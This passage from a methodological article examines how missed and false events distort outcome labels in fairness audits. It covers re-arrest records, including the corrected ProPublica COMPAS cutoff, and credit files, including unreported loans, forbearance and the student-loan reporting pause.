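In many linked datasets, people whose records fail to link drop out of the analysis, and *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) warns of selection bias when this happens more often in some groups. In a re-arrest study, people whose new arrests fail to link stay in the analysis and count as not re-arrested. Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2020), in *Dude, Where's My Treatment Effect?*, point out that researchers can't tell from a low match rate that links were missed, because they don't know in advance how many people should have a new arrest.

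They also worked out what linkage errors do to a comparison of two groups. In the notation used earlier, the base rate in the data can be rewritten as

$$p_a = f_a + (1-m_a-f_a)\,p^*_a.$$

If both groups have the same error rates $m$ and $f$, subtracting one group's base rate from the other's gives

$$p_1 - p_2 = (1-m-f)\,(p^*_1 - p^*_2).$$

If record matching misses 20% of true links and makes no false ones, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. The shrinkage depends on the sum of the two error rates, so a strict matching rule isn't cautious if it avoids false links by missing many true ones.

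Tahamont and colleagues tested record matching on Oregon court records that already had an identification number for each person. They varied the share of true matches with a discrepancy in the name or date of birth. Exact matching misses all of these, so its total error was 20% when the share was 20%. A machine-learning matcher trained on known matches cut that to 7.6%, with false links at 0.2%. When the share was 40%, total error was 40% for exact matching and 14.8% for the machine-learning matcher. Because the researchers chose these shares, the results don't measure how common discrepancies are in practice.

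Their formula comes from randomised experiments, where random assignment makes it reasonable to expect equal error rates in both groups. Racial groups aren't randomly assigned, so their error rates may differ. A group with many common surnames will tend to have more false links, and one whose names clerks often misspell will have more missed links. These errors can make the measured gap between the groups grow, shrink or change sign.

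ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 of its matches between people and criminal records and found that 3.75% were wrong, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, according to the economist Matias Barenstein's paper *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. Those 15 wrong matches are too few to usefully compare error rates between races.

### Time at risk

Local police can re-arrest only someone who is alive, free and nearby. Suppose two people each have a 3% chance of re-arrest in every month they are free. Over two years, the one who is free throughout has a 52% chance, and the one who spends six of those months in jail has a 42% chance. A group that spends more time in custody can therefore look safer than it is.

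*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with the records of people on probation or parole. Someone who breaks a condition of supervision, for example by missing an appointment, has committed a technical violation and may go back to jail, where they can't be re-arrested. That return to jail counts as a success if the label is a new arrest and as a failure if the label is any return to custody. Neither label shows whether the person would have committed a crime if left free.

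If re-arrest records don't track deaths, people who died during the follow-up can be counted as not having reoffended. Durose and colleagues used FBI and Social Security data to find and exclude 1,595 people who had died, out of a sample of 70,878. If they had kept them in, up to about one in eleven of the people without a new arrest would have been dead. Local police also can't re-arrest people who have been deported. Since only non-citizens can be deported, records that don't track deportation could understate reoffending in groups with many immigrants.

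ProPublica subtracted time in jail or prison for the original offence, and it kept people without a new arrest only if they had spent two years out of custody. Barenstein could not establish what happened to people in the file who died or left Florida.

### Arrests without a new offence

Police need only probable cause to make an arrest, so they sometimes arrest people who did nothing. The rate of such false entries, $f_a$, may differ by race. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that police arrested black men for trivial things all the time. She therefore read little into three past arrests of a black client, but took three arrests of a white client as a sign of serious trouble. One lawyer's recollection does not give a rate, but it is a reason to doubt that $f_a$ is zero or equal across groups.

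Old offences can also produce new arrests. If a man burgles a house in 2012, is released from jail in a separate case in 2013 and is arrested for the burglary in 2014, a label based on the arrest date wrongly counts him as a reoffender. Barenstein found people in the Broward file whose original offence took place long before they went to jail for it, and thought it plausible that they had only recently been caught. Basing the label on the offence date, where the file gives it, avoids this error.

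Technical violations are a further source of false entries. The Bureau of Justice Statistics classes probation and parole violations as "public order" offences, so an arrest for one can count towards the 76.6% re-arrest rate above. Some of these arrests follow a real crime that the authorities handled as a violation because that was quicker than a new prosecution. Durose and colleagues found almost the same re-arrest rate, about 77%, for people released with and without supervision. This is weak evidence that violations don't account for most of the re-arrests, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

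### ProPublica's two-year cutoff

The best-documented error in a re-arrest dataset is the uneven cutoff in ProPublica's COMPAS file. ProPublica collected arrests up to about 1 April 2016, so a two-year dataset should have excluded everyone scored after 1 April 2014. But ProPublica kept anyone who had either two full years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years, so people scored after that date stayed in the dataset only if they were re-arrested.

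The rule wrongly included 998 people, all of whom had a new arrest. After Barenstein removed them, 2,253 of the remaining 6,216 people had a new arrest, or 36.2%. In ProPublica's file, the figure is 3,251 of 7,214, or 45.1%. The published rate was 8.8 percentage points too high, which is 24% above the corrected rate. With an earlier cutoff in January 2014, which allows more time for custody, the rate is 36.3%.

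| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate, black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Re-arrest rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| PPV, black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| PPV, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| FPR, black defendants | 45% | 45% |
| FPR, white defendants | 23% | 23% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds, since the false positive rates are the same in both files. The false negative rate barely changes, because COMPAS rated 62% of the 998 people high risk, against 63% of the others with a new arrest.

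The error affects the other side's figures more. Northpointe's reply used the same file and relied on PPV. After the correction, the share of high-rated people with no new arrest rises from 39% to 48%, and the racial difference in PPV grows from about 4 points to about 6. This slightly weakens Northpointe's claim that PPV was similar for both races. The re-arrest rates Flores and colleagues gave for each score band are also too high.

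Chouldechova's result is algebraic, so the correction doesn't affect it, but the worked example changes. If white defendants had the black base rate, and PPV and FNR stayed the same, their FPR would rise from 23% to about 41% using the corrected counts, compared with 38% using the uncorrected ones. Barenstein lists several other papers that used ProPublica's files, and any base rate or PPV taken from the uncorrected version needs recalculating.

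Bao and colleagues list other faults that correcting the cutoff doesn't fix. The COMPAS scores in the file come from the pretrial stage, but the two-year window includes arrests made after the person's case had closed. Those arrests are the wrong outcome for a judge deciding on release before trial. The file also covers a restricted range of risk scores, which can make a tool look less accurate than it is. Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS as a generic test of new fairness methods.

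### Arrest, charge, conviction or prison?

A researcher worried about false entries can count re-offending only when a case goes further than arrest. Northpointe's validation study required a charge as well as an arrest, and the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, one of the tools that Zilka and colleagues examined, predicts reconviction. At each stage, prosecutors and courts drop some cases against innocent people and some against guilty ones.

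Take 1,000 people, of whom 500 offend again. Suppose police arrest 300 of the 500 and also arrest 20 of the others by mistake. The later rows use invented but plausible rates of attrition:

| Label | Reoffenders with the label | False entries | Missed reoffenders | People with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 300 | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| Charge | 240 | 10 | 260 | 270 |
| Conviction | 180 | 4 | 320 | 324 |
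| New prison sentence | 90 | 2 | 410 | 412 |

Counting convictions instead of arrests removes 16 false entries and adds 120 missed events. At these conviction rates, 60% for the guilty and 20% for the innocent, using convictions would mislabel fewer people only if more than a third of those arrested had committed no new offence. That seems unlikely for robbery but is easier to imagine for minor offences in a heavily policed area.

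Measuring return to prison instead of re-arrest is a poor way to avoid false entries unless the researcher can separate new sentences from technical violations. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2021) found that 82% of people released in 2008 had a new arrest within ten years and about 61% returned to prison, but the second figure includes violations of parole and probation. Data on returns to prison are also harder to get. In the bureau's study of people released in 2005, only 23 of the 30 states had the necessary data.

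Every label recorded after arrest, such as conviction, also depends on the decisions of prosecutors, judges and defendants who plead guilty. Suppose police arrest 300 reoffenders in each of two equally sized groups, but courts convict 180 in the first and 150 in the second because defendants in the second group have better lawyers. The conviction label then makes the first group look more dangerous, even though both groups have the same arrest rate.

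## Which missed payments never reach a credit file, and which entries are false?

A credit file can lack a default because the lender reports to no bureau, the payment was less than 30 days late, or the lender agreed to treat a late account as up to date. It can also contain someone else's default. Missing debts are well documented, but it is unclear how many defaulters go unrecorded as a result. False entries are probably rarer, but they do more damage than in criminal records because default is usually much less common than re-arrest.

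### One borrower, six labels

Just as researchers who use criminal records have to choose between arrest, charge and conviction, those who use credit data have to choose between degrees of lateness and several later events. Suppose a woman has a car loan with a payment due on the first of each month. She pays nothing from January through the start of April, then finds a job and pays everything she owes on 15 April. By that date her January payment is 104 days late.

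| Definition of default | Is she a defaulter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days past due | Yes | She passed this point on 31 January |
| 90 days past due | Yes | She passed it on 1 April |
| 120 days past due | No | She would have reached it on 1 May |
| Charge-off | No | The bank had no need to write off the loan |
| Bankruptcy | No | She never filed |
| Lender's loss | No | The bank got its money, apart from any cost of chasing her |

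If she had paid on 31 March, the usual 90-day label would have been "no" as well.

A lender charges off a debt when it records the debt as a loss in its accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy* sets the deadline for US banks at 120 days past due for a loan with fixed instalments and 180 days for a credit card debt. If the woman had caught up on 10 June, after 160 days, her bank should already have charged off a car loan but not a card debt. The policy also sets deadlines for charging off loans to people who have died and loans that turn out to be fraudulent, so a dataset that labels charge-offs as defaults can include a dead borrower, or the victim of an identity thief, as a defaulter.

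In *Personal Bankruptcy and the Accumulation of Shadow Debt*, Argyle, Iverson and colleagues (2021) found that the median time from a filer's first 90-day delinquency to the bankruptcy filing was 15 months, and the average was 22. Someone who first falls 90 days behind in month 12 of a two-year window and waits the median time files in month 27, too late to be labeled as a bankruptcy.

Whether the woman's 90-day label is an error depends on the true outcome the lender has in mind. The label is false if that outcome is a debt the lender never recovers. If it is serious trouble keeping up with payments, the label is right, and the four definitions below it in the table miss the event. Lenders care about both outcomes, and auditors should state which one they are testing.

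### Late accounts that count as current

Even "days past due" depends on the lender's rules. The Federal Reserve's policy lets banks handle partial payments in two ways. A bank can treat a payment of at least 90% of the amount due as a full payment, or it can add up the shortfalls. Take a borrower who owes $300 a month and always pays $270. At a bank with the 90% rule, this borrower is never late. At a bank that adds up the shortfalls, the borrower is a full payment behind after ten months and $720 behind after two years, which is more than two full payments. If both banks pass these statuses on to the bureaus, a 30-day label gives different answers for identical behaviour. (A 90-day label is "no" in both cases, because the shortfall doesn't reach three full payments until month 30.)

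Banks can also "re-age" a late card account, which means returning it to "current" without collecting all the arrears. The account must be at least nine months old, and the borrower must have made three minimum payments in a row or paid the same amount in total. A bank may re-age an account at most once a year and at most twice in five years. For loans with fixed instalments, a bank can extend the loan or defer a payment. The account then immediately appears as current, so a borrower who is 60 days behind and gets a deferral may never reach 90 days. According to the policy, prudent use of these tools is acceptable, but permissive use can "cloud the true performance" of a bank's loans.

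Deferrals could produce differential label error. If a bank grants them more readily to one group, or if people in that group are more likely to know that they can ask, the group will have fewer recorded defaults than other groups with the same amount of financial trouble. This is only a possibility, and it would need to be checked.

The reporting format can cause the opposite error. In 2009 the US government started a programme that lowered mortgage payments for struggling homeowners. Lenders' reporting format had no code for the programme, so they reported participants as making partial payments, which hurt their credit scores. According to Gibbs and colleagues, the industry's trade association added a code only after the Treasury asked for a fix.

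### From the lender to the file

Most furnishers (lenders, servicers that collect payments on a lender's behalf, and debt collectors) send data to a credit bureau once a month. They put their accounts into a standard format called Metro2, which requires the balance and delinquency status but not some other fields, such as the amount paid. The bureau rejects data it finds inconsistent, but it can't compare each entry with the lender's own books. It then uses software to match each account to a person's file. Researchers typically buy "archives", copies of the files as they stood at the end of a month.

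The main US law on these data, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, requires firms that report to credit bureaus to be accurate, but it does not require lenders to report. Federal student loans are an exception, because another law requires servicers to report them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2023), a firm that does report need not send its data to every bureau.

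Most large lenders report because the threat of a bad credit record encourages people to repay, and because lenders benefit from seeing each other's data. But a lender that reports has to format the data, comply with the law and give competitors information about its customers. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) shows that card lenders withheld payment amounts after competitors found a way to use them to work out which cardholders spend heavily and which carry debt from month to month, the two kinds of customer who bring in revenue. The share of this information that card lenders reported fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022, but it did not fall for other kinds of credit. This doesn't affect a 90-day label, because delinquency status is compulsory, but a model loses a useful input.

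The largest furnishers usually send data to all three national bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion), but some smaller ones do not. Suppose 100 people default, ten of them only on loans from a lender that reports to Experian alone. An auditor with Experian's data can find all 100, while one with Equifax's data can find at most 90. In the UK, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt compared the files of payday loan customers in 2017 and found differences between bureaus. Payday customers are an extreme case, so the size of those differences would be a poor guide to ordinary borrowers.

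### Debts that rarely appear

Besides payday and car title loans, Gibbs and colleagues list other debts missing from credit files: pawnshop loans, cash advance apps, many business loans and business credit cards, some car loans to people with poor credit, and most unpaid rent and utility bills. Loans from family, friends and illegal lenders never appear. All three bureaus have bought smaller companies that collect data on payday and similar loans. However, the coverage of those databases has changed a lot over time, and their older records are closer to a list of applications than of loans.

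Some unpaid bills enter a file only when a debt collector reports them. About half of the debts that outside collectors report are medical. In 2023 the bureaus stopped including medical debts under $500, though larger ones can still appear.

Buy-now-pay-later lending has changed the most since 2025. The best-known form, "pay in four", splits a purchase into four payments over six weeks, usually without interest. The reporting format has had codes for these loans since 2022, but few lenders used them. Affirm, a major lender, began reporting all its new loans to Experian on 1 April 2025, according to Experian's *Enhancing BNPL Transparency* (2025). Klarna and Afterpay declined to share their data for new credit scores that include such loans, as Grant (2025) reported in *Klarna and Afterpay Opt Not to Send BNPL Data to Credit Bureaus*. By February 2026 Affirm was still the only major company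 to report every pay-in-four loan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026). Lenders often do report their longer loans for bigger purchases.

Acree, Barnes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *“Buy Now, Pay Later” Beyond “Pay in 4”* that the six main companies lent $156.7 billion in the US in 2025, half of it as pay in four. Affirm made $6.3 billion of the $78.3 billion in pay-in-four loans, or 8%. The other 92% came from companies that do not report all such loans, so some are still missing from credit files. The Congressional Research Service puts pay-in-four lending at about $63 billion for the same year, which would make Affirm's share about 10%.

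Reporting buy-now-pay-later loans won't reveal every late payment. Nearly a quarter of users paid late in 2024, up from 18% in 2023, according to Federal Reserve figures in Axios' *FICO to incorporate buy-now-pay-later loans into credit scores* (2025). Lenders charged off only about 2% of pay-in-four loans in the years to 2023. The first figure is a share of users and the second a share of loans, so they aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that most late payers eventually pay, many perhaps within 30 days.

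If more pay-in-four lenders begin to report, recorded default will also rise among their customers, even if nobody's behaviour changes. The average pay-in-four loan was $131 in 2023, which makes one instalment about $33. A label that counts any account 90 days past due treats a missed $33 instalment the same as a missed mortgage payment. An auditor who compares 2024 with 2027 could mistake the rise for a real increase in default, unless the label leaves these loans out of both years.

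### The 7.4% estimate

Gibbs and colleagues quote an estimate that 7.4% of the total debts of people filing for bankruptcy did not appear in one bureau's files. It comes from Argyle and colleagues, who relied on the rule that people filing for bankruptcy must list all their debts, including those to dentists and landlords. They collected about 545,000 filings from four court districts in Utah, Minnesota and Florida between 2004 and 2018, and matched about 55,000 filers with mortgages to their credit files. For each filer, they subtracted the unsecured debt in the credit file from the unsecured debt in the court papers, and called the difference "shadow debt". The average was $41,680 and the median was $27,750. Filers with a lot of shadow debt tended to have a lot of medical debt.

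The estimate is a poor guide to other borrowers. Everyone in the matched sample had a mortgage, which makes total debt large and the missing share small. An earlier draft, *Personal Bankruptcy, Moral Hazard, and Shadow Debt* (2020), put shadow debt at 16% of liabilities, so the figure also depends on how the researchers define and measure it. People close to bankruptcy also borrow in unusual ways. When a change in wage garnishment rules led some of them to delay filing, each month of delay added 1.7 percentage points, or about $6,000, to the share of their debt that was missing. The increase came from people who had not recently lost a job, divorced or run up large medical bills, so Argyle and colleagues suspected that some were taking on debts they expected a court to cancel.

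A more basic problem with using 7.4% as the missed-event rate $m_a$ is that it is a share of dollars, while $m_a$ is a share of defaulters. Bankruptcies appear in credit files as public records, and the filers whose timing Argyle and colleagues studied already had a 90-day delinquency on file when they filed. Many of these people therefore have the right label despite the missing debts. The label misses defaulters who fall behind *only* on unreported loans, such as someone who keeps up a credit card but stops paying a payday lender. Bankruptcy filings provide little evidence of how many such people there are.

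### Gaps in time

US credit files don't show a payment as late until it is 30 days overdue, so someone who pays 25 days late every month has the same payment record as someone who always pays on time. This causes no error in a 90-day label, but it hides an early sign of trouble that a model could have used.

When a lender sells a large batch of loans or moves them to a new servicer, the accounts can also disappear from the files for a few months and then return under the new furnisher's name. A borrower who reaches 90 days past due during the gap may look fine in an archive from those months. Researchers with account-level data can often fill the gap, because each account includes monthly statuses going back 84 months.

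That string becomes less reliable after a severe delinquency, when some furnishers stop sending updates. A label for whether the account was *ever* 90 days late is mostly safe, since the event has already happened. But a label for whether the borrower later repaid may be wrong, because the account can still appear unpaid years after the debt was settled. If the label counts every account listed as delinquent on a given date, these stale entries become false positives.

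When a borrower disputes an entry, the account drops out of the file until the furnisher or the bureau has reviewed it. This happens whether or not the borrower is right, so an archive made during the review can lack a real default.

### Accounts in the wrong file

Bureaus match accounts to people by name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, and any of these can be missing or wrong. A mixed file is one that contains another person's account. If that account is in default, the mix-up can cause two label errors, a false entry for the person whose file gains the account and a missed event for the person whose file loses it. Identity theft also puts a debt in the wrong file, even though the software matches the details correctly, because the thief gave the lender the victim's details.

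A fragment file results from the reverse mistake, when the software fails to match two sets of accounts that belong to one person. A man with a credit card in one file and a defaulted car loan in another appears to be two people, only one of whom has defaulted. Fragments are most common among people without a Social Security number on file, people who move often and people with common names. Gibbs and colleagues suggest dropping files that contain only credit applications, and possibly files without a Social Security or taxpayer number, though they caution that the second rule may remove some of the people a researcher most wants to study. In a fairness audit, that rule could exclude many immigrants.

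Some credit files belong to people who have died. In 2016, a panel of Equifax data gave an estimate of 264.9 million US adults, 15.4 million more than the Census Bureau's estimate, even though many adults have no credit file. The excess grows with age and is largest among people over 70. Death can bias the default label in either direction, because a dead person's unused file with no debts looks like that of someone who never defaults, and a loan left unpaid after the borrower dies looks like a default.

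Furnishers also make mistakes. The original lender and the servicer may both report the same loan, so one default appears twice. The duplicate doesn't change a yes-or-no default label, but it inflates a count of delinquent accounts. A furnisher may also report a closed account as open, or a paid one as late.

### How common are false entries?

In the best-known measurement, from 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to harm their access to credit. The false-entry rate $f_a$ for a two-year label is probably well below 5%. The FTC's figure covers any harmful error, and most negative entries can stay in a file for seven years, so errors have more time to accumulate. The figure does not measure missed events, because a default that never reached the file does not harm the borrower.

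The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for consumer lending, receives more complaints about credit reporting than about any other subject. The complaints show that problems persist, but not how many credit files have them.

More recent evidence is indirect. Akana and Lee (2025), in *How Well Do Survey Self-Reports Align with Administrative Data?*, asked 1,750 people in spring 2023 about their loans and compared the answers with each person's credit file from the same month. None of their nine comparisons was about missed payments. On average, 72% of answers agreed with the file. Agreement was 89% on whether someone had a car loan, while 6.5% of respondents said they had a car loan that was missing from their file and 4.5% didn't mention one that was in it. Some of the 6.5% may have borrowed from lenders that don't report to credit bureaus, and some of the 4.5% may have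 had a stranger's loan in their file. But people also forget, misread questions and pay loans off, and Akana and Lee treat the file as the benchmark.

When an event is rare, even a low false-entry rate can make a large share of the recorded events false. Suppose 5% of borrowers really default, and the files miss 10% of those defaults and wrongly record a default for 1% of the other borrowers. Out of 10,000 borrowers, 450 have a correct default label and 95 have a false one, so about one recorded default in six is wrong. With the same error rates and a true base rate of 50%, as in the earlier examples about reoffending, 4,500 labels would be correct and 50 false, so about one in ninety would be wrong. A value of $f_a$ that is negligible in re-arrest data may therefore matter in credit data.

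### Income, age and race

People with no credit file are disproportionately young, without a bank account, or from some racial and ethnic minorities. Akana and Lee cite an official estimate that 2.7% of US adults had no file in December 2020, and that another 9.8% had a file but no score. An audit based on credit files leaves out people with no file, so it may not describe the population that a lender serves, even if its labels are correct.

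Unreported loans are a more direct source of differential label error. The Congressional Research Service reports that pay-in-four loans are more common among younger people, non-white people and people with low credit scores. Affirm, the lender that reports all its pay-in-four loans, says that 71% of its customers have at least near-prime scores, compared with 35% of pay-in-four users in a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study. The comparison is Affirm's own and covers different products, but it suggests that the lenders that don't report have riskier borrowers.

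If two groups default equally often, the one that relies more on unreported loans will look safer in credit files. Mixed files could have the opposite effect. If people in that group more often share names or lack a Social Security number, their files may also contain more of other people's defaults.

Nobody appears to have measured either effect by race. Akana and Lee found that personal characteristics mostly did not explain whether someone's answers matched their file, which is weak evidence against large differences in accuracy between groups. But they studied only people who had a credit score and whom the survey company could match to a file, so their sample was least likely to include people who tend to have fragment files or no file at all.

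## What happens to default data when reporting is suspended?

When lenders stop reporting missed payments, recorded defaults fall regardless of how many payments borrowers miss, then jump when reporting resumes. Unlike the permanent absence of payday loans from most credit files, a suspension hides late payments only between certain dates, on debts that normally appear. The same 90-days-late label can therefore mean different things in 2019, 2022 and 2025. In the largest recent case, credit files showed almost no late payments on US federal student loans for nearly five years.

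### The student loan gap

In March 2020 the US government paused payments on federal student loans and cut the interest rate to zero. Payments fell due again 43 months later, in October 2023, but missed payments were still not reported to the credit bureaus during a twelve-month "on-ramp". Missed payments reappeared in credit files in the first quarter of 2025.

*Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the recorded delinquency rate rose from under 1% to nearly 8% in that quarter. Derby's *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (2026) gives the latest figure as 10.9%, for the third quarter of 2026.

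| Quarter | Student debt 90 or more days past due | Student debt newly 90 days past due, total over four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | under 1% | 0.70% |
| Q1 2025 | nearly 8% | 8.04% |
| Q3 2025 | 9.4% | 14.26% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.3% | 10.86% |
| Q3 2026 | 10.9% | 7.72% |

The third-quarter figures come from Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, and the others from the New York Fed itself. According to the bank's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026), the flow in the last column is a sum over four quarters. All of 2024 contributed only 0.70%, so the first quarter of 2025 must account for at least 7.3 of the 8.04 points. Almost as much new serious delinquency appeared in credit files in those three months as in the whole year to September 2026. Probably, borrowers who had stopped paying at different times all appeared in the files as delinquent together, since so many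 are unlikely to have run into trouble at once.

About 5.6 million people whose credit files showed no late student loan at the end of 2024 had one at least 90 days late three months later. Their credit scores fell by an average of 74 points if they started below 620, 140 points if they started between 620 and 719, and 177 points if they started higher. More than 2.2 million people lost over 100 points.

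A federal student loan goes into default after 270 days of missed payments. New York Fed economists estimated that about 1 million borrowers defaulted in the last quarter of 2025 and another 2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 (*Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause*, Liberty Street Economics, 2026). By June 2026, more than 9.3 million people were in default, about 400,000 more than in March (Blake, *Student loan delinquency is hitting older borrowers hardest*, 2026). More defaults may follow, since federal data showed 3.5 million people past due and 1.2 million near default (Farrington, *1.2 Million Borrowers Are At Risk Of Student Loan Default*, 2026).

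The timing of the new defaults suggests that the count of missed days restarted when the on-ramp ended. Someone who had paid nothing since October 2023 would have reached 270 days in the summer of 2024, yet new defaults first appeared in credit files more than a year after that. If so, payments missed during the on-ramp never entered the files, even after it ended, and the file of a borrower who skipped all twelve payments and then began paying shows none of them.

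### A non-defaulter who paid nothing

For example, a lender scores a woman at the end of June 2022 and checks her file 24 months later. Her only debt is a federal student loan. Her first payment after the pause is due on 15 October 2023, and she pays nothing. She is 90 days late on 13 January 2024. By the end of June 2024 she has missed nine payments, and the first is 259 days overdue. Her file contains no late payment, so her label is $Y=0$.

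For the first 15 months of her two years, she owed no payments, so she couldn't miss one. Her record correctly shows no default for those months, but that is no evidence of whether she would have paid, just as six months in jail are no evidence that a person would have stayed out of trouble. For the last nine months, she owed money and didn't pay it. Those months make her case a missed event and raise $m_a$ for her group.

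The mix depends on the date of the score:

| Scored at the end of | Months with no payment due | Months due but unreported | Months with normal reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| June 2019 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| June 2021 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2022 | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| June 2023 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| September 2024 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Every two-year window that began between the end of March 2018 and the end of August 2024 overlaps the suspension. The next unaffected window closed at the end of September 2026. A developer who trained a model on people scored in 2021 and tested it on people scored in 2023 would see student loan defaults in the test data but almost none in the training data, and could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped working.

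Even the data for the window that closed in September 2026 are incomplete. About 7 million borrowers were in SAVE, a repayment plan that litigation had put on hold, and very few of them had resumed payments by May 2026. The model's inputs will be affected for longer. Account histories go back 84 months, so until September 2031 the histories that models use will omit payments missed during the on-ramp.

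Borrowers with no payment due can also distort the default rate after reporting resumes. In early 2025, more than 20 million federal borrowers were not in repayment, and another 5 million had a monthly payment of zero, which some income-based plans allow. The share of all student loan borrowers who were at least 90 days behind or in default was 13.7%, close to the 14.4% in early 2020, but it was 23.7% among those with a payment due. An auditor who counts borrowers with no payment due as successful payers will make a group with many of them look safer than it is.

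### Who has this debt?

In early 2025, at least one in four borrowers over 40 with a payment due was more than 90 days late, while borrowers under 30 had the lowest rate. If on-ramp borrowers had the same age pattern, a disproportionate share of the missing defaults are those of older borrowers. People who entered default in late 2025 and early 2026 were 38.9 years old on average, compared with 36.4 before the pandemic. The pause could explain part of that increase, since someone who would have defaulted in 2021 may have defaulted in 2025 instead, when they were four years older. The New York Fed economists still see a real shift, because the share of defaulters aged 50 or over has grown.

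The rates also vary by state. In Mississippi, 44.6% of borrowers with a payment due were seriously behind, compared with 13.7% in Illinois. Neither of the two New York Fed posts breaks the figures down by race, and state rates are a poor substitute. Mississippi has the largest black share of any state's population, but West Virginia, one of the whitest states, had the third-highest rate, at 34.0%. In an older study, from 2016, Judith Scott-Clayton and Jing Li found that black college graduates owed more than white graduates, and that the gap more than tripled within four years of graduation.

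A group with more student debt can look safer during a suspension, as can a group whose loans never reach the files. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in each of two groups fall 90 days behind on at least one debt. In the first group, 80 of them are behind only on a student loan, and in the second group, 20 are. With student loan reporting suspended, the default rate in the files is 12% for the first group and 18% for the second, although the true rate is 20% in both. The missed-event rate is 40% in the first group and 10% in the second.

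The real difference could be smaller, because many people who default on student loans also fall behind on other debts. Among the recent defaulters, 56% of those with a credit card were past due on one, as were nearly 40% of those with a car loan and 20% of those with a mortgage. A label that counts any account 90 days late would include some of these people even if their student loans went unreported. The percentages don't show how many, because each covers only people with that kind of debt and doesn't separate accounts 90 days late from those less overdue.

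### Pandemic relief on other loans

Many borrowers with mortgages, car loans or credit cards got individual "accommodations" from their lenders rather than a universal pause. These included deferrals and periods of forbearance in which they could pay less or nothing. Gibbs and colleagues warn that delinquency was under-reported between March 2020 and August 2023, because lenders could report late payments on accounts with accommodations as non-delinquent.

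Under the CARES Act, the US pandemic relief law of 2020, an account that was already delinquent kept the same delinquency status during the accommodation instead of getting worse, according to *Credit Reporting Relief from Natural Disasters* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025). Suppose three neighbours stop paying their mortgages in June 2020. The first was up to date and gets forbearance, so his file shows no late payment. The second was already 30 days late and gets forbearance, so his file stays at 30 days. The third never asks for forbearance, and by autumn his file shows a 90-day delinquency, so he is the only one with a default label even though all three missed the same payments.

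Like ordinary deferrals, forbearance could produce differential label error if one group found it easier to get. Guttman-Kenney cites research showing that frictions at the firms that handle mortgages affected who received it, though this finding doesn't measure differences by race.

Some researchers therefore use a broader measure, which Gibbs and colleagues trace to a 2021 paper by Cherry and others. It counts both recorded delinquencies and accommodations on car loans, mortgages and revolving accounts such as credit cards. This includes the two neighbours with forbearance, but also people who accepted forbearance as a precaution and kept paying. Guttman-Kenney quotes reports that lenders turned down mortgage applicants who had a forbearance code on file but were making full payments.

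Suppose 40 of 1,000 borrowers have a recorded delinquency and 60 others have an accommodation. If 30 of those 60 missed payments, 70 borrowers are behind in total. The standard label counts only the 40 recorded delinquencies and misses 30 people, while the broader label counts all 100 and wrongly includes the 30 who kept paying. Which label is better depends on how many people with accommodations kept paying, which may also differ between groups. The broader measure sensibly leaves out student loans, because the federal pause covered people whether or not they were in difficulty.

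### Records removed for good

The bureaus have also deleted whole types of record with no plan to restore them. After consumers complained about errors, the New York attorney general investigated the three national bureaus. The resulting agreement, the National Consumer Assistance Plan, led the bureaus to delete tax liens, many civil judgments and some debts in collection. Reporting of medical debts in collection has dropped substantially since 2017, partly because of such changes and partly because the bureaus adopted a $500 minimum in 2023.

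A label based only on loans 90 days past due is unaffected, but some researchers define financial distress more widely and include collections. Under that definition, a man with an unpaid $400 hospital bill could be labelled a defaulter in 2016 but not in 2024, even though he behaved the same way both times. Gibbs and colleagues note that summary variables supplied by the bureaus can make a change in reporting look like a change in behaviour. With account-level data, a researcher can see which records disappeared and leave them out of every year.

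Deleting records doesn't necessarily make the data worse. The settlement was meant to improve accuracy, so it probably removed some false entries as well as real debts. Guttman-Kenney also cites a 2025 study by Duarte and others that found no meaningful loss of predictive performance without medical debts.

### Disaster flags

After a hurricane or wildfire, a lender can add a comment code, or "disaster flag", to a customer's account. Guttman-Kenney counted flags in a 10% sample of TransUnion files and estimated that 68 million US consumers had at least one between 2015 and 2024, nearly seven times the number who went bankrupt. No law requires the flags. Lenders decide which accounts get them and for how long, and most last no more than six months.

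The two main scoring systems treat flagged accounts differently. VantageScore disregards negative information on a flagged account until the lender removes the flag. The flag has no effect on a FICO score. If a man misses three card payments after a flood and his bank flags the card, his FICO score falls at once and his VantageScore falls when the bank removes the flag. A missed payment on his unflagged car loan lowers both scores at once. It is usual to have both kinds of account, since people with a flagged account have flags on only a third of their accounts on average.

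The flags don't seem to help people borrow. Guttman-Kenney compared people in the same small area, with similar credit records, whose first flags arrived one month apart. The earlier flag raised VantageScores by 1.5 points on average, and by 10 points for people with a previous delinquency. But the people flagged earlier opened 14% fewer new accounts than the baseline average, perhaps because some lenders treat a flag as a warning.

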